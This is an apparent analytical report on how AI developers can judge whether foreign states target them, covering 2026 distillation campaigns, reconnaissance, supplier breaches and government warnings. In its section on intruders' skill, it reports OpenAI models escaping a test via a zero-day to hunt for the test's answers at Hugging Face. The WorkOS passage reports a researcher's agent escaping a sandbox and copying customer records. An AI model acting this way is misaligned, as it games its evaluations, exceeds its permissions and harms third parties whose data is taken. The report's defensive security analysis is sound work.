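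| Company | Period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026, period not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026, period not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026, period not given | Over 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
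| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

DeepSeek's summer campaign involved less than a tenth as many exchanges as Alibaba's in total, but about half as many per day. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, so software must have been sending them.

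The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them together would double-count some exchanges. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the earlier figures, from a letter dated 10 June. Even if all 28.8 million of those exchanges fell in May and early June, more than 122 million would remain for the eight weeks to the end of July, and the daily rate would have more than tripled. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found accounts it had missed in June, in which case part of the apparent growth reflects better detection.

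The counts also mix different activities. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and Anthropic believes it saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges for training. Alibaba used Claude to collect training data and to help build software for its own AI research. A counted exchange could be a customer's question, an engineer's coding problem, or an example used to train a rival model.

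### How Anthropic linked the accounts to companies

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions. For the February campaigns, it cited matching network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

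The metadata is the strongest evidence against particular companies, because an outsider has no obvious reason to imitate a named Moonshot executive in data that only Anthropic can see. But Anthropic has described these matches without publishing the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused companies, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

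Other American companies have reported similar behaviour. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect outputs. Google described attempts to copy its Gemini models that same month. As early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. These reports make it more likely that the practice is real and widespread, but they are not fully independent of Anthropic's because the companies share information about the accounts they find.

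It is less certain which Chinese company sent which traffic. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies use the same proxy services. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic could see the original conversations on its platform but would have needed other evidence to learn who bought the transcripts.

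### What the accused companies and Beijing replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters in February, nor did Alibaba immediately respond to Reuters in June. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the most specific reply, after White House officials accused his company in July of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 model to build Kimi K3. He wrote sarcastically that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

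This is a good objection to any claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but it does less to rule out a smaller contribution. Companies can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, and some customers had used Fable 5 before July. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would *restore* access after the American government lifted export controls on the model. The dates are also irrelevant to Claude's older Opus models, which received the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed.

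China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations about K3 as lacking "any actual evidence" and called them a double standard. The ministry also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The state-run Global Times had already quoted a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, who dismissed Anthropic's claims against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back China's technology. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, identify Tian as a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused in September.

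Much of the argument concerns whether distillation is theft. Several of the experts whom Shen cites pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a July letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged American policymakers not to confuse legitimate uses of the technique with unauthorised copying. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American developers have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. As a result, no judge has had to decide whether Anthropic is right about what the account records prove. The legal question hardly matters to a security team, however, because the legality of distillation does not determine whether it reflects a foreign government's interests or purely commercial ones.

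### Does copying show that a state wants the weights?

A large commercial market could account for most of the volume. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but people there will pay for it. Uren describes a chain of sellers who register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Their customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. The sellers can offer these discounts partly because they sell logs of their customers' conversations to companies that train models, so some of the copying is a by-product of ordinary demand for Claude.

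The AI companies also have an obvious commercial motive, since a better model attracts customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second. But Zhipu, which had tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the model's safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the protections were weaker. An intelligence officer with orders to obtain Fable could not accept such substitutes.

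The Chinese state may still benefit from the copying. Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts in which the Chinese military sought systems built on DeepSeek's models, and argues that copied abilities can reach the military and intelligence services through such contracts. This shows that a government has a use for the results, but not that it asked anyone to copy a particular developer's model. The evidence against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, also lacked proof of a government request. Even the American agencies that issued a warning in September 2026 did not allege state direction, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, which summarises their view as tacit encouragement from Beijing.

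Distillation also does little to distinguish one developer from another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported it in the same month. Companies copy the models that perform best, and a foreign service would rank developers partly by the same standard. Security staff who have already accounted for their model's quality therefore learn little more from seeing it copied. Suppose that a company with a leading model has a 95 per cent chance of finding a large distillation campaign in a given year if it is a priority target, and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. Finding one would raise the estimated probability that the company is a priority target from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. The number of exchanges wouldn't change this much, because a popular model attracts more copying whether or not a government is interested.

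It is harder to say whether copying makes the theft of weights more or less likely. Distillation can substitute for theft. If Chinese companies can reproduce most of a model's abilities within months, their government has less reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal the original. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders find it difficult to measure how much a distilled model gains. Anthropic's researchers tested the technique and found significant improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

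A company that copies a model on a large scale would presumably like to have the model itself. A student model only approximates its teacher, and the copier still has to pay for computers and engineers to train it. Copying through a public product also can't reach models that the developer hasn't released to the public. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it restricts to selected users. A government that wanted those models would have to go through someone with access or steal the weights.

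A developer's countermeasures against distillation could make stealing the model's weights relatively more attractive. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, encrypts the original, and makes suspicious users prove their identity. If these measures work, copying Claude through its outputs becomes harder while demand for its abilities stays the same. A fall in distillation after such a change is therefore no reason to relax protection of the weights.

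Distillation would be much stronger evidence if it overlapped with an attack on the company. A security team could check whether the servers behind the fraudulent accounts also appear in phishing emails to the company's staff, as they did for SweetSpecter's ChatGPT accounts. It could also check whether a known distiller's prompts contain the recruiters' questions about unreleased projects. Both checks require the people who ban accounts to share their records with the people who protect employees and networks. In a large company, these may be separate teams with little reason to talk.

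## Probing of networks and suppliers

Someone who wants to get into a developer's network first has to learn which of its computers can be reached from the internet, who administers them and which outside firms can log in. This is part of *reconnaissance*, which means gathering information about a target's staff, systems, suppliers or premises before trying to get in. The developer's logs record some of this work, but they also record activity by many outsiders with no particular interest in the company.

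### Traces of reconnaissance

A scan is a connection attempt that tests whether a computer responds and what software it runs. The server's log records the time, the sender's IP address and the service the sender tried to reach. Sign-in logs record the usernames people try, and security staff can check whether an attempted password appears in a known leak from another website. Public records of new domain names show when somebody registers one that resembles the company's.

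The details of a probe can show how much the attacker knows about the developer. Attempts to log in as people who left three years ago probably come from an old leaked list, whereas attempts to log in as members of a team formed last month require recent research. A lookalike domain that copies the public homepage may be meant to trick customers, but one that copies the name of an internal tool means somebody has been studying the staff.

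Most questions about a company's people and buildings never reach the company, so the evidence of them is usually held by someone else. A receptionist may remember a caller who asked which floor the hardware team works on, but such cases are the exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked AI models about large companies' suppliers and the staff hierarchies of their finance, security and personnel departments. One attacker wanted the exact make and model of a particular person's computer and asked for photographs of that person using it, a request that only the AI provider could have seen.

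### Separating targeted probing from the background

Criminals, academic researchers, search engines and security companies all scan the internet continuously, so every connected computer receives probes. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. A developer whose app was among them might have found a stranger using its keys, even though the attacker had not targeted it specifically.

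State groups also probe large numbers of organisations. According to the American security company CrowdStrike (2026), a China-linked group it calls MURKY PANDA tried to guess passwords at more than 340 organisations, most in the United States. Background noise is also increasing. CrowdStrike finds that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as people do.

A developer can remove much of this background by comparing itself with similar firms. For example, scans of a company's remote-access servers might double in a quarter, from 100,000 to 200,000. If scans of comparable companies rose by 90 per cent over the same period, the background accounts for 90,000 of the extra 100,000. Staff can then discard scans from any sender that also scanned the other companies. The few hundred that remain are worth reading one by one.

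A rise in scanning across all kinds of software companies probably follows the announcement of a new flaw in common software. If only AI developers see the rise, someone may have become interested in AI. A rise at only one developer could still have an ordinary cause, such as a new product that put more servers online, so the companies should compare scans per exposed server and allow for differences in what each can detect.

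Attackers can use a new IP address for each victim, so an address that appears in only one company's log may still belong to a mass scan. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT27, a China-linked group, use Google's Gemini model to help build what was probably a system for relaying traffic through other people's routers and mobile connections. Matching the order and timing of requests across companies is harder than matching addresses, but it identifies some of these scans.

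### Decoys

A *decoy* is a password, key, document or server that has no legitimate use, so contact with one is much rarer than a scan and easier to investigate.

What the company learns depends on where it puts the decoy. A fake key in public code will mostly attract automated collectors like the one that searched the Android apps. The same key on an internal page that requires a login will catch someone who already has access. The company can also plant several decoys that would appeal to different intruders. If an intruder ignores a file labelled as model weights and opens a fake folder on export controls, the company learns something about their purpose.

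Suppose an internal decoy file has an 8 per cent chance of catching someone in a year if the developer is a priority target, and a 1 per cent chance if it is not. One confirmed contact would raise a 10 per cent belief that the developer is a priority target to 47 per cent, while a year without contact would lower it only to 9.4 per cent. These figures are invented, and they assume that staff have ruled out backup software, security testers, and the company's own AI agents, which may open every file they can find. Even then, a decoy can detect an intruder but not identify one, because a criminal looking for something to sell would open the same file.

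### What an intruder's skill still shows

The sophistication of an attack used to help investigators work out who was behind it, since few groups could afford the staff for a complex operation. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It had found a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each running campaigns against multiple victims, and it judged that any of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

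The criminal cases best support this judgement. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit it. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers at a small Indian firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in 2026. They were testing OpenAI's security and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

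One unusual example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intruder, which took about 17,600 actions over five days, turned out to be OpenAI's own models. They had used a zero-day to escape from a test and were looking for the test's answers.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it could see only attackers who used Claude. The best state hackers may use private tools that are still far ahead of everyone else's. So the cases show that a skilled attack need not come from a state, but not that criminals have caught up with the top powers. This affects the likelihood ratio used to judge whether a state is responsible. If zero-days were once five times as common in state intrusions as in others, finding one would have raised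 the probability of a state attacker from 20 per cent to 56 per cent. If they are now only one and a half times as common, finding one raises it from 20 per cent to 27 per cent.

| What the defender records | What it used to suggest | What it suggests now |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-day | A well-funded team | Much less, since criminals can find them with AI |
| Malware that changes after each detection | Programmers assigned to the operation | Little, since AI agents can rebuild it automatically |
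| Fast work against many victims at once | A large staff | Little, since one person can direct many agents |
| Tools known from a state group | That group or a close partner | Less, if anyone can download them |
| Repeated attempts on one company | A person who keeps deciding to continue | Still a good deal, if the attacker changes plan and not just software |
| The choice of victims and of what to copy | What the attacker wants | Nearly as much as before |

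Shared tools lose their value quickly. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) compares ARTEX, an AI system for testing a network's defences, with older testing tools that attackers adopted much more slowly.

The choice of victims has remained more informative because people still make it. In the operations that Anthropic studied, humans set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The Russian operators who stole a drone's software kit, for example, spent several days working out how its vision system was built. An automated agent could have carried out every step, but a person had to choose the drone as a target. The choice of target shows what an attacker wants but doesn't identify the attacker, as the criminal's attempts to get an unreleased Claude model showed.

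Persistence is harder to judge now that AI agents can rebuild malware automatically, because ten new versions in a week may reflect a single human decision. It is a stronger sign that the developer is a priority target when an attacker who has failed to breach the servers begins targeting the employees who administer them.

### The 58 per cent figure

On 9 June 2026, CrowdStrike announced that China-linked groups were behind more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies from April 2025 to March 2026. TechInformed gives the full breakdown as 58.5 per cent for China, 22 for North Korea, 14.6 for Iran and 4.9 for Russia.

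The denominator includes only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and attributed to a state. It leaves out FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the North Korean group that gets jobs at technology companies under false names, because the group's volume of activity would have skewed the data. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of espionage, since the group mainly wants money, but it changes the ranking. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounted for 47 per cent of all state-sponsored hands-on operations against the sector. If that figure and China's share describe the same set of intrusions, including the group would reduce China's share to about 31 per cent and raise North Korea's to about 59 per cent.

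Criminals carried out 65 per cent of all hands-on operations, which would leave China with at most about 11 per cent of the total.

The number of cases may also be small. The four published shares match 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, or multiples of those numbers. If the total was 41, reassigning four cases from China to other countries would take China's share below half. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that the country opposes hacking, and rejected what it called "vilification and smears".

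Even with a perfect count, the percentage could not show how high a priority any one developer is. It measures each attacker's share of the attacks, so a company with a hundred state intrusions and a company with two would have the same percentage if the mix of countries were the same. AI developers are also a small part of the sector, which includes computer hardware, chips, software and IT consulting. Some victims were probably targeted only as a way to reach someone else. For example, SUNRISE PANDA targeted technology companies' mail systems in East and Southeast Asia, which may have given it access to government messages.

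CrowdStrike titled its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", while its blog post on the same research calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target". A developer that knows a state was behind an intrusion, but not which one, could use the breakdown to make a rough first guess. To estimate how high a priority it is as a target, the developer needs to know how often attackers chose it over comparable companies.

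### The 2023 breach of OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes the company's response, citing two people familiar with the incident.

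Executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and, according to TechSpot, also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security.

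Some OpenAI employees feared that China could steal the technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical safety work, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company said his security concerns were not the reason.

Nothing published since contradicts the executives' view of the hacker, so they may have been right. But their reasoning was weak, because "no known ties" is reassuring only to the extent that the company could have discovered ties. If its investigators had a 30 per cent chance of finding an existing link, failing to find one would lower a 20 per cent suspicion that a state was involved only to about 15 per cent. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others and demanded records that a company can't get. In the later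 case of the recorder at OpenAI, prosecutors could describe the suspect's private messages.

OpenAI's executives judged the breach partly by who had taken the information and whether it concerned customers. But an intelligence service would have wanted the stolen design details, and a private individual could have passed them on or sold them. A breach like this is good evidence that someone with fewer resources than a state could get in, though it does little to show that a state had targeted OpenAI.

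### Was the developer the aim?

An attacker may use a supplier's access to get round a developer's own defences, but criminals may also break into a supplier without targeting the developer. To tell these cases apart, staff can look at what the attacker did after discovering whose data they had reached.

For comparison, the Russian operators in Anthropic's report compromised at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi, which exposed many guests. They then used the guest records to narrow their focus to people connected with Ukraine.

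In most published cases involving AI developers, investigators have described the attackers' steps only broadly. In November 2025, attackers used a text-message scam to break into Mixpanel, a data analytics company, and SiliconANGLE (2025) lists OpenAI as one of the affected customers. The stolen data included names and email addresses of users of OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) warns them that someone could use the data for phishing.

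On 31 March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into Axios, a programming library that developers download more than 100 million times a week. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process at the company downloaded and ran the compromised version. The process had access to the certificate that proves a Mac app comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

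SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that experts attributed the Axios attack to North Korean hackers. If OpenAI logged this as "state-linked attackers reached our signing process," the entry would be accurate but would greatly exaggerate the evidence that OpenAI was targeted. OpenAI was one of many victims, and Google considers the group financially motivated (Çıtak, 2026).

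Six weeks later, a self-spreading program came through another library, TanStack. It reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories. OpenAI had sped up its rollout of new protections after the Axios incident, but those two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) concludes that attackers increasingly go after shared tools "rather than any single company".

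The same program reached a developer's device at the French AI company Mistral (2026) and led to the publication of poisoned versions of its software packages. Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure, but the security company Aviatrix writes that a criminal group called TeamPCP stole nearly five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code and demanded $25,000 for it. The price suggests that the thieves wanted quick money. Almost any intelligence service could also afford it, so stolen code can end up with a state that never targeted the company.

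An untargeted breach can also make a targeted one easier. TeamPCP had earlier planted code in LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI services. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, because the breach might have exposed training methods (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026).

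In April 2026, members of a private online forum devoted to finding unreleased models gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to locate Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) adds that they guessed its address partly from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the supplier's systems. Anthropic was plainly the target, but no report connects the group to a state.

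Criminals were also behind the October 2026 breaches of Fireworks, which sells computing and software for running AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the first breach to a well-known group that wanted money. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they copied datasets. The second attack was more selective than poisoning a public software library.

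The WorkOS case shows the risk of attributing a supplier breach to a foreign service too early. WorkOS sells login systems, and the Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers. On 30 October 2026, WorkOS found that someone had copied customer records from a sales tool. The intruder had used ARTEX, which a China-linked group had also used against other victims, so a security team at either developer could easily have concluded that a foreign service was targeting them. On 6 November, WorkOS traced the intrusion to a security researcher's AI agent, which the researcher said had escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

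A supplier breach is much stronger evidence of targeting if the attacker ignored the supplier's other customers. If a supplier has 1,000 customers, five of them AI developers, an intruder who copied the files of three customers at random would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of picking only AI developers. That pattern would rule out chance, but not a criminal who knows which customers are rich. The developer would still need to know what the intruder searched for, including whether they looked up its name. Only the supplier has logs of those searches, so the developer needs a contract that lets it see them.

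## Government warnings and evidence from the attacking state

A supplier's logs may show what an intruder searched for, but they rarely show who sent the intruder. A government has a better chance of finding out, because its agencies can intercept messages, seize servers and recruit informants. American officials issued several public warnings in 2026 that touched on AI developers. A developer that treats every warning as evidence about itself will soon conclude that it is a priority target, so it should consider how much each kind of warning could reveal about a single company.

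| Kind of warning | Who receives it | What one developer can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | Everyone | Attackers in general are becoming more capable | Five Eyes statement, June 2026 |
| Warning to a sector | AI companies as a group | Somebody is interested in the industry | White House memorandum, April 2026 |
| Advisory naming attackers and affected models | Everyone | Who has gone after which products, and how | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 |
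| Classified briefing | A few employees with security clearances | Possibly what a particular service wants | Seldom public |
| Victim notification | One organisation or person | Somebody has targeted that recipient | The 2024 tip to OpenAI about SweetSpecter |

The order is approximate, since a secret briefing about an intelligence service's plans for a specific company would be more useful than a call about a single phishing email. But the warnings from which a developer can learn the most about its own position generally reach the fewest people.

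### What attackers can do with AI

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that frontier models will transform both hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It advises organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can reach critical ones. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that the statement does not specifically cite secret sources for its forecast.

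The statement concerns what people can do with AI models, not attempts to steal them. The five governments would have had the same reason to publish it if no foreign service had any interest in Anthropic or OpenAI, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. It still matters to a developer's defences. If AI lets a criminal gang do what only a well-funded team could do before, any organisation's protections against criminals become less effective.

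### Warnings to the industry

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the heads of federal agencies in a memorandum that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He attributed them to foreign entities based mainly in China, which he said were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

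Kratsios named no companies in the memorandum, according to Defense One (2026). But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that the next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February.

The overlap makes it hard to say what the memorandum added. It may have only repeated Anthropic's own evidence, if officials had relied on the company's account records, or it may have independently confirmed that evidence, if an intelligence agency had intercepted messages inside the Chinese companies. Kratsios' phrase "has information indicating" is consistent with either source. As Just Security observes, the public debate until then had relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were being copied.

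China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

In the memorandum, Kratsios also committed the administration to telling American AI companies about the "tactics employed and actors involved". This may prove more useful to developers than the general accusation about China, because they could compare these details with their own logs.

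By July, officials were also publicly naming a company. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3. The day before that report, former officials spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about a different danger, spying on the AI companies themselves.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) held the hearing of 21 July as part of a review of threats 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI was not the main subject, and the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, mentioned it alongside quantum computing, drones and biological threats. But Defense One took the headline of its article, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), from what the witnesses said about AI companies.

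Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the committee that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said private companies now make up much more of what counterintelligence has to protect. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms.

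Defense One's account mentions no new incident at an AI developer. Cilluffo infers that China's spies must be targeting AI developers because the companies have something China wants. That is a good reason for a leading developer to start with a fairly high estimate of the chance that it is a priority target. But a developer that has already taken its models' quality into account should not raise the estimate again because a witness makes the same inference. The witnesses may know of secret cases, but a developer can't weigh a case that nobody has described to it.

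If American agencies have neglected Chinese spying on companies, as McMaster complained, they are less likely to notice an operation against a developer, so the absence of a warning from them is weaker evidence that the developer is not a target.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave evidence to the same committee at a later hearing. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he calls the frontier labs "prime targets for foreign intelligence services". His main examples are the conviction of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, and the April memorandum. Security staff who had already logged both would double-count them by adding his testimony as a third item.

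### The September advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the year's most detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). CISA is the American federal agency responsible for protecting civilian networks and infrastructure. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They also argue that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

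| Company | Dates given | American models | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training data for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Tried to make Claude Code take itself for a MiniMax product |
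| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 series | Coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

A developer whose models appear on this list can search its records for the companies and periods in question, but it can't infer its rank as an intelligence target. Claude appears in all six entries and GPT in five, which may only mean that Chinese engineers wanted the best coding models. It may also mean that Anthropic gave the government more of its records than other developers did.

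Some of the details are also wrong or oddly chosen. The agencies say DeepSeek did its copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of models for that period includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant newer versions and given the wrong dates. Moonshot's entry includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself offers as a free download under a permissive licence. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but a developer should check any entry against its own logs before relying on it.

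The agencies' only judgement about Beijing's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence writing, "likely" conventionally means a probability between 55 and 80 per cent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction. Awareness is also weak evidence that any developer is a priority target, because a government would probably know how its leading AI companies train their models whether or not it had told its spies to steal from Anthropic. After February 2026, it could also have learned of the allegations from press reports.

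The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they find with other model providers and cloud companies. All three actions concern the developers' products and would do little to stop someone from stealing the weights. If a developer wrongly suspects an ordinary customer, that customer would also get worse answers without knowing it.

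### Denials, delay and the diplomatic calendar

China's foreign ministry responded on 9 September. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

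The commerce ministry went further, repeating its July complaint of a double standard and threatening countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, that the American agencies provided no evidence. That claim is too strong, because the agencies describe routes and techniques in some detail. But outsiders can't check those descriptions against the account records behind them.

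The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry did not address the claims about individual companies, and that no company was known to have rebutted them. A reply could have disputed specific details, such as the dates in DeepSeek's entry. The general denials do little to show which accusations are true, because Beijing would probably have issued them whether or not the accusations were true.

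Both governments also had political reasons for what they said and when. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* notes that the April memorandum came a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. The September advisory came shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. An accusation before negotiations may give the accuser something to bargain with, and it may also help American companies, whose Chinese competitors often charge less.

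Politics can also hold back a warning. Lawfare cites a June Reuters report that the administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Because diplomacy can hasten or delay an accusation, a run of public warnings is a poor measure of how fast foreign activity is growing, and a few months without warnings may only mean that a summit is approaching.

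The warnings also came late. The agencies themselves say the copying had gone on for nearly two years before they published the advisory. Anthropic had named three of the six companies seven months before the advisory. If the agencies are right, a developer that waited for the government before investigating its users' accounts would have missed the campaigns behind several generations of Chinese models.

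### Private warnings

A *victim notification* is a private warning from a government agency or service provider that a specific organisation or person is being targeted. It begins when someone outside the company finds evidence of the targeting. Police may find a list of its employees on a seized server, an intelligence agency may intercept an order to target it, or an email company may see a known hacking group writing to its staff.

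Whoever finds the company's name has to decide whether a warning would reveal how they found it. If they do warn the company, they may pass on only a few dates, addresses or file names and leave out anything that could identify the source. The recipient has to check that the warning is genuine, since an impostor could use the same story to get into the company. Staff can then search their records for the details and contact the affected employees.

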